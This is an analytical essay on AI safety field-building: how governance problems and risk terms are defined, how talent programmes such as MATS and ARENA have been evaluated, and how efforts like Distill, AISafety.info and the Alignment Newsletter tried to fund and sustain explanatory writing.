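Reuel and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* for a different audience, technical researchers who want to contribute to governance and the people who fund them. The paper describes the tools that governance needs and nobody has fully worked out how to build, whereas Bengio and colleagues mostly describe what researchers know about AI and its risks.

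Watermarking illustrates why both kinds of work are useful. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software identify AI-generated text or images. Many policymakers like the idea, but Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing methods are good enough for what policymakers want, or whether they will still work as AI improves. Policymakers mainly need to know not to rely on watermarks too heavily, while researchers need to know which technical problems remain.

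Reuel and colleagues arrange these problems in a grid. The rows are abilities that people governing AI need, such as assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying claims about it and keeping it secure. The columns are what they apply these abilities to, namely data, computing hardware, models and systems in use. The cell for verification and hardware, for example, includes the problem of confirming a chip's location, which a government might want to do if it restricts exports of advanced chips.

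Another table lists where readers can start according to their background, with four parts of the paper for a mathematician or statistician and 17 for a cryptographer. Each section can be read on its own and includes example research questions, and there is a two-page brief for policymakers. This addresses what Olah and Carter call noise. A cryptographer can find the relevant problems without reading about all the others, though the individual problems are no easier to understand.

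Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid's categories overlap and don't cover everything, and that many of the tools are still hypothetical. Some of the goals also conflict. Giving outside researchers more access to a model helps them find its flaws but can make the model harder to secure. Even if every problem in the grid were solved, someone would still have to decide between access and security, and many questions in AI governance are not mainly technical.

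Several of these works share contributors. Bengio co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Ben Bucknall, who co-led that paper, led a chapter of the 2026 international report, and Stephen Casper contributed to the paper, the report and the AI Risk Repository. This overlap makes it less likely that the works differ because their writers didn't know about each other. A fairly small group can also heavily influence the terms and categories that everyone else learns.

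### The case against settling terms early

Agreeing on one set of definitions could save the time people waste on competing ones. Slattery and colleagues argue that a shared vocabulary would also reduce confusion and make studies easier to compare. They quote a joint American and European roadmap on AI risk that calls shared terminology "essential". But there are good reasons to be careful about standardizing definitions, especially while the technology is changing quickly.

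A definition can become out of date and still be hard to replace. Maas gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which restricted "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. He also cites the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send them through space without completing an orbit. Both definitions were clear, but they no longer matched the purpose of the rules.

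A bad definition in a law does more harm than bad notation in physics, because companies have to obey it and courts have to apply it until lawmakers change it. Computation thresholds for AI models could become obsolete, as the limits on computer speed did, if developers learn to get dangerous abilities out of smaller models.

Agreeing on a word can also hide a disagreement about policy. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. They note that the European Union's AI Act instead uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. They class loss of control over an AI system under malfunctions, but Uuk and colleagues count it as a systemic risk. Two officials could therefore both promise to reduce systemic risk and have different problems in mind. A standards committee would settle the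 confusion if it chose one meaning, but it might also be deciding which risks a rule covers, which is a political decision that could easily be mistaken for an editorial one.

Terms can also favour one community's concerns. "Frontier AI", a term central to the Bletchley summit, draws attention to the newest and most capable models. An AI ethics researcher who studies discrimination by older, simpler systems could reasonably object if it became the standard term for what governments regulate. Maas also cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers tend to define AI by comparing it with humans, while AI researchers more often define it by its technical functions. Krafft and colleagues suggest that the human comparison might lead policymakers to focus on future threats.

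The term "AGI" has a similar problem, because frequent use of it can make AGI seem inevitable. People may then discuss how to prepare for AGI and forget to ask whether companies should build it at all. But Maas sees a democratic advantage in keeping the term. Several leading companies say that AGI is their goal, and the public can more easily hold them to account for that goal by using the same word, even if AGI turns out to be unachievable.

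Vague terms can still cause harm despite these arguments. In many countries, courts give undefined terms in a law their ordinary meaning, which may not be what the experts who proposed them intended. If "frontier model" is undefined, a company could also choose a definition that excludes its own models. A law needs to say what it covers, and a research paper should too. It is harder to justify requiring every law and paper to use the same definition, because their purposes differ.

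The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* argues that different terms suit different situations and that the field can keep using several. Maas agrees that no single term is best for every purpose, but he thinks the community may eventually have to commit more deliberately to some terms.

The AI Risk Repository compromises by keeping each document's original wording alongside a shared category. Readers can search for one kind of risk across many vocabularies without anyone having to give up their own terms or claim to agree. But somebody has to read and classify every new list, which Slattery and colleagues say depends on continued institutional support. They promise to mark the database as an archive if they can no longer maintain it.

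## Newcomers and courses: surveys and programme evaluations

People who already work on AI safety can usually cope with a term that has four meanings because they know which one a colleague has in mind, but a newcomer may not know there is more than one. In 2022, a newcomer writing an introduction to the field during a programme called Refine recalled being fairly confused at first by posts about specific proposals. The posts relied on unstated assumptions that readers could fill in only if they already understood the research agenda behind the proposal.

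Some of the missing background was simple, such as that people use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" interchangeably, or that "AI safety" can also mean the safety of self-driving cars. The newcomer cleared up many of these confusions by talking to people, especially at Refine. The confusions look more like research debt than the result of a hard subject, because a colleague can explain an unstated assumption in a minute, but not difficult mathematics. Still, this is one person's recollection, and that person had got into a programme with plenty of people to ask. Guides like this one probably leave out the experience of newcomers who gave up on the posts, since they are unlikely to have written one.

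Studies with larger samples cover jobs more than reading. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to join the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who develop talent. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, cites a review by Weronika Żurek that suggests the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. A better reading list wouldn't fix those shortages. Nobody seems to have measured how long newcomers take to make a first contribution, or how much of that time they lose to bad explanations.

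Many more people are now applying to training programmes. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026, with dips in between. Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold rise over three years. If both figures are right, most of that rise must have come before 2024. Applications to ARENA, a five-week technical course in London, rose from about 370 to 571 between its two runs in early 2026. These counts include repeat applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the latest applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before.

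### What the courses teach

BlueDot Impact runs the AI Safety Fundamentals reading course, which is the closest of the three programmes considered here to a pure syllabus.

ARENA teaches the programming skills that technical safety research requires. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, one on reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards), and one on evaluations of language models. They spend the final week on a project of their own. Later exercises use earlier skills, so participants build a small transformer before they look for circuits inside one. They work in pairs after a morning lecture, and teaching assistants help when they get stuck.

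MATS is mostly an apprenticeship. Fellows do research with a mentor for 12 weeks, and MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. A newcomer who does well there may have learned from a reading list, but could equally have learned from the mentor or benefited from having three months free to work.

### What the evaluations found

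BlueDot's headline result is that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters, who audited the published evaluations of 17 talent programmes, found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no description of the method behind the figure. The 25% could be a share of everyone who finished or only of those who answered a survey. If only 40% of graduates had answered and none of the rest had found such a role, the share of all graduates would be 10%. The figure also covers only jobs, so it can't show whether graduates understood the readings.

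ARENA provides much more detail about its run in May and June 2026. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished and completed surveys before and after the course. They rated their own skills out of 10 and estimated how long they would have needed to learn the same material to the same standard on their own. The course spent one week on each topic.

| Topic | Self-rated skill before | Self-rated skill after | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
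|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Participants estimated that the four weeks of teaching had replaced a total of 9.6 weeks of private study. This is close to what a measure of research debt should capture, but it is a guess by people who had just enjoyed the course and had not tried studying the material alone. They also reported gaining the most confidence in evaluations, a topic they thought they could have learned alone in little more than a week, so a large rise in confidence may not mean that a course saved much time.

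Another weakness of self-ratings is that people's idea of a 5 changes as they learn what there is to know. ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought they had been broadly right, two thought they had overrated themselves, and a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves, which would exaggerate their improvement. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could give a similar one at the end of the programme and rely less on self-ratings.

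Ratings of a course's enjoyment and its effects can also move in opposite directions. Participants rated their enjoyment of ARENA's previous run 9.7 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the later run. But their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose by 0.4 points in the previous run and 1.3 in the later one.

The most useful alumni survey from MATS covers its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. In 2024, 72 of those alumni (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. During or since the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

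The 46% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. It implies about 157 alumni, of whom roughly 56 said they were working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. MATS now says in its recruitment material that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. That is possible, but the survey alone can't confirm it.

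MATS received 123 replies to a later survey, in the third quarter of 2025. Its breakdown by cohort covers 106 respondents, about 64% of whom had published something since taking part in the programme. The share was about 77% for the older cohorts and 36% for the two most recent, which had had less time to publish. The employment figures are harder to use because the categories overlap, with 94% of the newest cohort counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

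### A good result from a course that does nothing

When the five-week ARENA course ended, six of its 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. ARENA states that all six had received their offers before the course began, so the course cannot have caused any of them. Without that detail, the figure could be misleadingly advertised as a 23% placement rate.

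ARENA counts two other participants as placements that would not have happened without it, because they entered hiring processes as a direct result of attending. This is better evidence of an effect, but neither had a job yet, and they might have heard about those or similar openings elsewhere. Eight of the 26 had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so a later job in the field would hardly be a career change for them.

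The same problem can affect data on the jobs people find after a course. Suppose 570 people apply for 30 places on a course that doesn't change anyone's chance of working in AI safety. Of the applicants, 120 are so committed to the field that each has an 80% chance of working in it two years later. For the other 450, the chance is 20%. The course admits 24 committed people and six others. The table also shows the 30 applicants ranked just below those admitted.

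| Invented group | Committed | Others | Expected share working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted (30) | 24 | 6 | 68% |
| All rejected (540) | 96 | 444 | 31% |
| Just missed a place (30) | 22 | 8 | 64% |

The course could truthfully report that 68% of its graduates went on to work in AI safety, more than twice the share of rejected applicants, even though its graduates would have done just as well without it.

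Real programmes look for people like the committed group. ARENA selects partly on how likely applicants are to pursue AI safety, and ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, wants people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. If a BlueDot graduate then does well at a bootcamp and later at MATS, all three programmes can count that person's career as a success.

Thomas-Walters thinks the most informative figure from MATS may be the 30% of alumni who would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who ran AI Safety Fundamentals at BlueDot, similarly wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested.

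In a MATS survey of its alumni, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers hides a big difference, since "possibly" is compatible with a fairly small effect. It is also hard for alumni to know what they would have done that summer without MATS.

In reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, not to find only people who would never have got there otherwise. This is a reasonable goal for a programme whose staff expect advanced AI soon. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Evaluations therefore have to record when people reached their first job or paper, because a count taken two years later could completely miss the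 benefit of starting a career six months sooner.

### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

Applicants who narrowly missed a place are a much fairer comparison group for participants than rejected applicants in general. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below an admission cutoff. If the two groups were nearly alike when they applied, a sudden difference in their later careers at the cutoff is probably due to the programme. Researchers could follow both groups through public records, such as job profiles and conference papers, instead of relying on alumni to answer a survey.

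None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published such a comparison, or one with any other kind of control group. The nearest example Thomas-Walters found in the effective altruism movement was a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh. They surveyed people who attended community conferences and compared their changes over time with those of non-attendees, but did not use the conferences' admission decisions.

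Some evidence suggests that applicants who narrowly miss admission are similar to those admitted. Kidd has said that many rejected MATS applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) found that what people put in their applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These results suggest that small differences near the cutoff mean little, but they cover only people who were admitted, so they don't show that the test failed to screen out weak candidates.

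The latest MATS round would be a good place to start, because it had about 63 people on the waiting list and roughly 120 who received offers. Individual mentors ranked their own applicants and made the final choice, so there was no single cutoff score, and simply comparing the two groups would be easier than using a true discontinuity design. If about 70% of these people later worked in AI safety, a comparison of this size would reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points but would usually miss one of 10. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling several programmes. A course like ARENA has fewer than 30 participants, which is too few to show much on its own.

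Some rejected applicants reapply and get in, and others take a different course. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, which is useful to a funder choosing between programmes but could make training as a whole look less valuable than it is. Poor records may also make the comparison harder. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* criticises many organisations for putting everyone they reject into one category, however close they came to getting in.

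Another objection in the discussion of the audit was that a few exceptional people may produce most of a programme's benefit. They would have got in easily, so studying applicants near the cutoff does not measure what the programme did for them. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side has the data to settle this. Comparing applicants near the cutoff is more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether to run the programme at all.

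A lottery among strong applicants would give clearer evidence, and a commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS try it for one round. Kidd objected that the mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that the field may not have time to spare for a weaker cohort. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to checking what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected.

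Some funders may know more than they have published. In Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an employee of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving says its surveys and conversations suggest past programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people now working in AI safety. Kidd says the same organisation has investigated MATS in detail but never published the investigations. Outsiders can't tell whether they used a comparison group. One bootcamp responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, and said it would aim to follow up applicants rejected from its next cohort.

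Even if a programme clearly affected participants' careers, the field might not have gained a researcher. If an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme only changed who got the job. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

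### Readings, mentors, money and contacts

A near-miss comparison would measure a whole programme, and the syllabus may be a small part of it. ARENA's estimate of 9.6 weeks doesn't isolate the syllabus either, because participants imagined studying the same ARENA content, already chosen and ordered, without supervision. If the estimate is right, the time saved comes from lectures, teaching assistants, partners and a fixed timetable. One participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen" rather than faster learning.

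When ARENA asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned skills and knowledge and 12 mentioned personal connections. Participants also said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. Similarly, the newcomer at Refine learned from conversations what the written work had left out.

MATS participants value contact with other people even more. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentoring. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A CV entry or a reference can help someone get a job without teaching them anything, though it may save the employer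 some work in finding good candidates.

Money seems to matter less to many MATS alumni, by their own account. After hearing from them, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for its winter 2023–24 programme. But the respondents had been able to attend, and people who could not have afforded to attend on a lower stipend may see it differently.

A programme could measure the effect of its syllabus alone by sending the readings and a study plan to a random half of its rejected applicants, and to the other half a few months later. If it tested both groups' knowledge just before the second group received the material, the difference in scores would show how much people learn from the syllabus without mentors, stipends or a London office. The trial would cost little, and nobody would lose a place on the course.

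### Whether everyone should read the same things

A syllabus saves newcomers time by leaving things out, which also gives the people who write it influence over what a generation of researchers considers important. Transformer raises the concern that in a close community with shared funders and offices, a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities. The 2022 newcomer's guide described researchers' differing definitions of the alignment problem as a possible strength, because they may lead to progress on different kinds of failure. If newcomers all learn the same definition first, some of that variety could disappear.

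Courses can also narrow the range of careers people consider. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programmes select and train people for research, although the field has a greater need for people who can run organisations or do advocacy. At ARENA, 18 of the 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course. They may have learned what suited them, or absorbed the preferences of the people around them.

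Selection can have a similar effect before participants start reading. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the programme scored applicants from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. This may help identify people who have thought about the subject, but an applicant with good reasons for an unusual ranking would lose points.

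The usual reply is that a syllabus can change. ARENA says that AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months, and for its 2026 summer run it added a chapter on alignment science and new material on AI control, reinforcement learning and interpretability. One participant asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability now that companies' priorities are shifting, and others requested more on red-teaming and on supervising systems that are hard for people to check. Newcomers who ask friends what to read also get a narrow selection, but a published syllabus at least lets other people see what is missing and complain about it.

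Revising a course is more likely to add missing new techniques than missing older work, because participants can ask for a technique they have heard about in conversation but are unlikely to request work that no tutorial has mentioned. However often a course updates its readings, all participants still read the same ones. A course could counter this by assigning critics of the methods it teaches, or by letting participants choose between several reading sequences, although each extra choice uses up some of the time the syllabus was meant to save.

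## What happened when people tried to fund and publish distillations

Since 2016, people in machine learning and AI safety have tried to get more explanations written by running a journal, offering prizes, training beginners and paying writers. Each attempt relied on a guess about what was missing, such as recognition, skill or money. The organisers' accounts are a good source on what the work required and why some of it stopped, but contain much less about what readers learned.

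### A journal for explanations

Distill published interactive articles about machine learning for about five years. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025), an essay for the Topos Institute, gives the example of t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as a simple map. A researcher who reads about t-SNE in an ordinary paper may learn which settings worked, but not why they were chosen or how the method compares with others. Distill's 2016 article on t-SNE used interactive diagrams to explain how the method behaves.

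Distill's founders thought distillations were rare because academic institutions didn't see them as real scientific publications. They reasoned that if a journal published distillations, authors would get credit and write more of them.

In July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that might become indefinite. They explained in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed the journal's founding theory. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in Distill did little to persuade the conservative ones. They had also come to think that a lack of places to publish held authors back less than the effort each article took and the unusual mix of scientific and design skill it required.

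The editors, all volunteers, had been supplying much of that effort and skill themselves. They often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, which they compared to writing a short article of their own.

The editors also had conflicting jobs, because they had to help authors improve an article and then decide whether to reject it. Some editors contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, but accepting it would have meant judging their own work. Because few people had the right skills, editors also wrote a fair share of the articles, and critics accused them of using the journal to promote themselves. In response, the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have found valuable.

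Several of Distill's volunteers burned out, and reviews slowed. The editors worried that the journal's existence was discouraging other people from starting something better. They considered handing it over but wanted to preserve its original character. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites instead, using Distill's free template.

The editors gave no data on hiring or promotion, so their claim about institutions is an impression, though a well-informed one. Five years may also be too short for universities to change what they reward. Distill was also an especially labour-intensive kind of distillation. According to Oderinwale, each piece required a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. A plain text with a good worked example might need only the specialist.

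### A call for specialists

In *Call For Distillers* (2022), Wentworth proposed that explaining other people's research should be a specialist job. He thought many technical alignment researchers were mediocre or worse at explaining their results, and that even the good ones needed a lot of time. He had recently published a result about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it decently took so much work, and he still wasn't satisfied with the explanation.

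Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller takes published research and explains what it is for, finds the intuitive idea behind the argument and invents new examples. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their ideas. This saves the researchers time, and a good example may also help with the research.

Both roles require someone who can follow a mathematical argument, come up with examples unaided and write or draw clearly. Distillers also have to do most of the work of understanding the researchers, or they will use up the researchers' time instead of saving it. An independent distiller has to do this largely alone. An adjunct first has to find a team to work with, which Wentworth expected to be the hardest part, and then has to write decent explanations quickly, without too much perfectionism.

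Wentworth's example of an independent distiller was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. His example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Wentworth believed that Xu was doing this mainly to prepare for technical research, and expected many others to do the same. If so, the field would keep losing adjunct distillers as they became good at the job, although some might become researchers who write clearly.

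At least one commenter wanted to hire distillers. Another suggested looking for technical writers who had worked on complicated software. These writers would already know how to explain technical work, but many would have to learn the research first.

### Prizes and training for beginners

Much of what followed was aimed at students and newcomers. A commenter who recommended the post wanted to establish distillation as a way for people to start contributing to alignment. This aim differs from Wentworth's, since a good first project for a beginner may not produce an explanation that anyone else needs.

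In spring 2022, an effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest for university students, with a top prize of $2,500. According to *Calling for Student Submissions*, entrants had to explain a piece of alignment research more clearly and add a new example or application. The organiser hoped to recruit computer science students and get those already interested in alignment more involved, with useful distillations as a further "potential" benefit.

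The group received 48 submissions from 26 universities. Five people working on alignment judged them, with two scoring each submission. The organiser awarded 17 prizes, which total $9,000 if the top two were paid as advertised. First prize went to an explanation of one of Wentworth's own research programmes.

The organiser and others spent roughly 130 to 150 hours on the contest, or about three hours per submission. That is far less than the 50 hours Distill's editors often spent on an early article, but the contest team spent its time on tasks like advertising, fundraising and judging, not on helping authors improve their work.

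The contest seems to have worked better at finding people than at helping readers. The organiser thought it would be worth the time if it led a few more people into AI safety careers, and reported that the winner seemed to be at about the right level for MATS. Most of the Berkeley entrants were new to the group, though Berkeley had only five submissions. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the distillations helpful, as did a couple of other readers.

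When the contest opened, one commenter worried that beginners might write distillations that seemed good but contained subtle misunderstandings only a specialist would notice. Specialists judged the contest entries, but people who find a distillation on a forum have to decide for themselves whether to trust it.

Another group of organisers tried to teach distillation. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week trial starting in September 2022, with three to five groups of three or four people. Participants would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation useful, three weeks studying and explaining a piece of research, and a final week reviewing how the trial had gone. The organisers said they weren't sure themselves what makes a distillation great.

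One applicant thought the course was too theoretical at the start, and that people would learn more by writing something in the first week and getting feedback on it. The applicant also called distillation a "Plan B" in case a career in research engineering didn't work out. If many capable people see it that way, teaching them to distil won't produce many of the specialists Wentworth wanted.

A commenter on Wentworth's post later looked back on distillation projects, including contests and exercises at MATS. The commenter wrote that some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and that the word "distillation" in a title had become a little off-putting. In the commenter's view, good distillation takes a lot of skill, and most of the people attempting it were beginners. Writing distillations was a reasonable way for them to learn, but together their work made the good distillations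 harder to find. The commenter also noted that Wentworth had called for distillers rather than distillations, and that contests don't automatically produce people dedicated to the work.

This is one reader's impression, and nobody seems to have rated the distillations from before and after 2022. But if the impression is right, an attempt to reduce research debt added to what Olah and Carter call noise.

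### Whether distillation is a separate job

Some commenters doubted that distillation was a distinct activity. One pointed out that researchers are often confused at first by something they read and gradually work it out, but don't always write down how. Someone preparing to teach the same material may find a mistake in it, which is original research.

Another commenter thought the distinction made more sense in mathematics, where a theorem can be correct but badly explained. Much of alignment is closer to a long argument across papers, posts and talks, in which people constantly restate, criticise and clarify each other's ideas, so it is hard to say which contributions are distillations. The same commenter asked why alignment needed a special word when other fields use "writing", "teaching" and "explaining".

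A third thought the word "distillation" wrongly suggested concentrating an idea, when readers need a longer explanation. The core of an idea often fits in a few sentences, but readers can't follow them because the steps are too large or depend on things they don't know.

Whether to give researchers more time to write or hire specialists depends on whether explaining and research are the same activity or require different talents. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, about a later programme whose fellows wrote several explainers, supports hiring specialists because it claims that there isn't really a correlation between producing good research and communicating it well.

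The first commenter had also spent months on explanatory writing, and suspected that the work had taught them more than it would teach any reader. If this is common, a contest or course can be worthwhile even if nobody reads the results, but the number of distillations it produces is a poor measure of how much research debt it has removed. Beginners could also get most of the benefit without adding to the noise by showing their drafts to a tutor and publishing only the best ones.

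### A reference site with paid writers

Rob Miles also started AISafety.info, or Stampy, a website of questions and answers about existential risk from AI. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* explains that directing people to the right parts of the field takes a lot of hard-to-find knowledge. A single site that suited many kinds of reader would save newcomers from having to know whom to ask.

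AISafety.info ran two three-month paid writing fellowships in 2023. For the second, *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* offered at least five people $2,500 a month to work full time. In a funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team reported grants of about $46,000 and $54,000 for writing fellowships, and the offer of another $75,000.

By October 2023, the site had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The first two grants work out to about $360 per published answer. This is only a rough guide to the cost, because volunteers also wrote and edited answers, and the fellows worked on drafts that weren't yet online.

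The site had 15,000 unique visitors in the 30 days before a potential donor asked about its traffic. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, warned that this figure was a poor guide to longer-term traffic, since the team had done almost nothing to promote the site. The donor also asked how long people stayed and how the site helped them, but Kaas gave no figures for either.

The project later ran short of money. AISafety.info's appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, opens with "Stampy is about to die". It says that running costs are usually about $12,000 a month and that a skeleton crew was getting by on $6,000. The team wanted $40,000 to keep going for three or four months, but the donation page shows only $395 raised. The site was still publishing in February 2026, when Alignment Research Feed listed a new article from it. The appeal is undated and may have come before or after that article, so it is unclear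 whether the project has recovered.

A reference site needs regular funding because its writers have to update its answers as the field changes. Distill's articles could stay online with little further work after the editors stopped, but a site meant to reflect current knowledge becomes less reliable if nobody maintains it.

### A newsletter that relied on one person

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley. Each issue summarised new research and gave an opinion on it, mainly to help other researchers decide what to read. He also kept every summary in a public spreadsheet, which people could search when they came across an unfamiliar paper.

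In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah estimated that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, and that he would have spent about half of that time on similar reading anyway. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours in total. About 450 people opened each issue, so it would make up for that time if each of them saved two or three minutes more than they spent reading it.

Shah then looked for help. By September 2019 he had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and someone else to handle publishing, according to *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where the newsletter began. But by the time of *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing and the rest wrote only occasionally.

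Shah still considered the recruitment a success. The new writers had been easy to train, and most had produced a fair number of good summaries before drifting away. He could have kept recruiting replacements, but decided not to because he had become more selective and wanted the newsletter to reflect his own view of the field.

The *Alignment Newsletter* had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to its EA Forum page. In issue 172, Shah apologised for a long gap, admitted that he had been a bit tired of writing the newsletter, and said he couldn't realistically promise a weekly issue. Shah's latest audio edition in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is number 173, dated 21 July 2022. The newsletter seems to have stopped after a little over four years, when it had more subscribers than ever.

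Having one main author also carried a risk for readers. In 2019, Shah thought that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter, so a mistaken belief could spread through it and then look well supported because so many people held it. He wasn't very worried, since each issue contained many ideas and researchers were unlikely to change their whole outlook because of a summary. The AISafety.info team, by contrast, says in *What is this site about?* that it tries to represent all the major positions when researchers disagree. This gives readers a broader picture but takes more work, because the writers must understand each position well enough to explain it fairly.

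### A proposal for doing it at scale

Oderinwale's essay proposes three ways to make distillation easier to sustain. Researchers could share ready-made explanations and diagrams and embed them in new papers. Readers could improve explanations together, as they do on Wikipedia. Universities and funders could credit people for the work, for example by counting how often others reuse an explanation.

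Reusable parts would help most with the design work that made Distill's articles so laborious. A diagram of how t-SNE behaves could serve hundreds of papers that use the method. However, Distill had offered a free template for years, and its editors still thought that the effort and rare skills required were holding authors back. Oderinwale acknowledges that someone also has to make the first set of diagrams.

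Getting people to contribute for free may be harder. Oderinwale notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on preprints, have no comments. AISafety.info has attracted volunteer writers and developers, but it has also had to pay people. The newsletter's contributors gradually stopped contributing even though they could be paid.

The proposal for more academic credit is close to what Distill tried. Distill gave its articles permanent identifiers like those of journal papers, but its editors didn't think this sort of status changed many minds. Direct support from universities and funders could work better, because they decide whom to hire and what to fund, while Distill had to persuade them. But credit wouldn't have solved the editors' other problem of having to reject people they had mentored.

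Several of these projects found people willing to start but had trouble getting skilled ones to stay for years. The contest easily attracted beginners. Distill had highly skilled editors but didn't pay them, AISafety.info paid its writers from short-term grants, and the newsletter slowed down when one busy person lost motivation. Paying a few good distillers a long-term salary would address this problem more directly than another prize or venue. None of these projects tried that long enough to show whether it works.

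Stopping isn't the same as failing, since Distill's articles and some of the newsletter's summaries may go on saving readers time.

### What readers understood

The organisers mostly counted visitors, subscribers and submissions. These counts show whether a distillation attracted people, but not whether it helped them understand the research better. The newsletter has the most detailed figures, and the numbers of people in the last two rows were calculated from its subscriber counts and average rates.

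| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Opened a typical issue | Just over 50% | 39% |
| Clicked on a link | 10–15% | 4% |
| People opening an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| People clicking on a link | About 90–130 | About 100 |

The number of people opening an issue doubled, but the number clicking through to the original research stayed about the same. The lower click rate could mean that readers had become less interested. But Shah had also begun to write fewer summaries that merely advertised a paper and more that explained its main ideas, so readers may have had less need to read the original.

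Shah couldn't find out much from the readers either. In the first year, apart from one colleague's comments, he received a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found it very hard to tell why the ones he didn't already know had subscribed. He expected that far more people skimmed the newsletter than read it thoroughly. One reader, a self-described relative layperson, found it useful when it explained an idea through a familiar analogy or model, but didn't come away with a deep understanding of the papers.

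AISafety.info got more specific feedback when it asked for help before its full launch. One reader, who wasn't an AI expert, read the introduction as a newcomer would and asked what the "increasingly capable" AI systems it described were capable of. Another found the site's expanding menus so confusing that they discouraged further reading. The team accepted both criticisms and told the first reader that an introduction for everyone has to leave some claims unexplained, run too long or cover less ground.

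The team also built a chatbot that searches the alignment literature and summarises what it finds. A project member watched two months of screen recordings of chatbot sessions and reported in *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* that most of the early use came from the site's own developers testing it.

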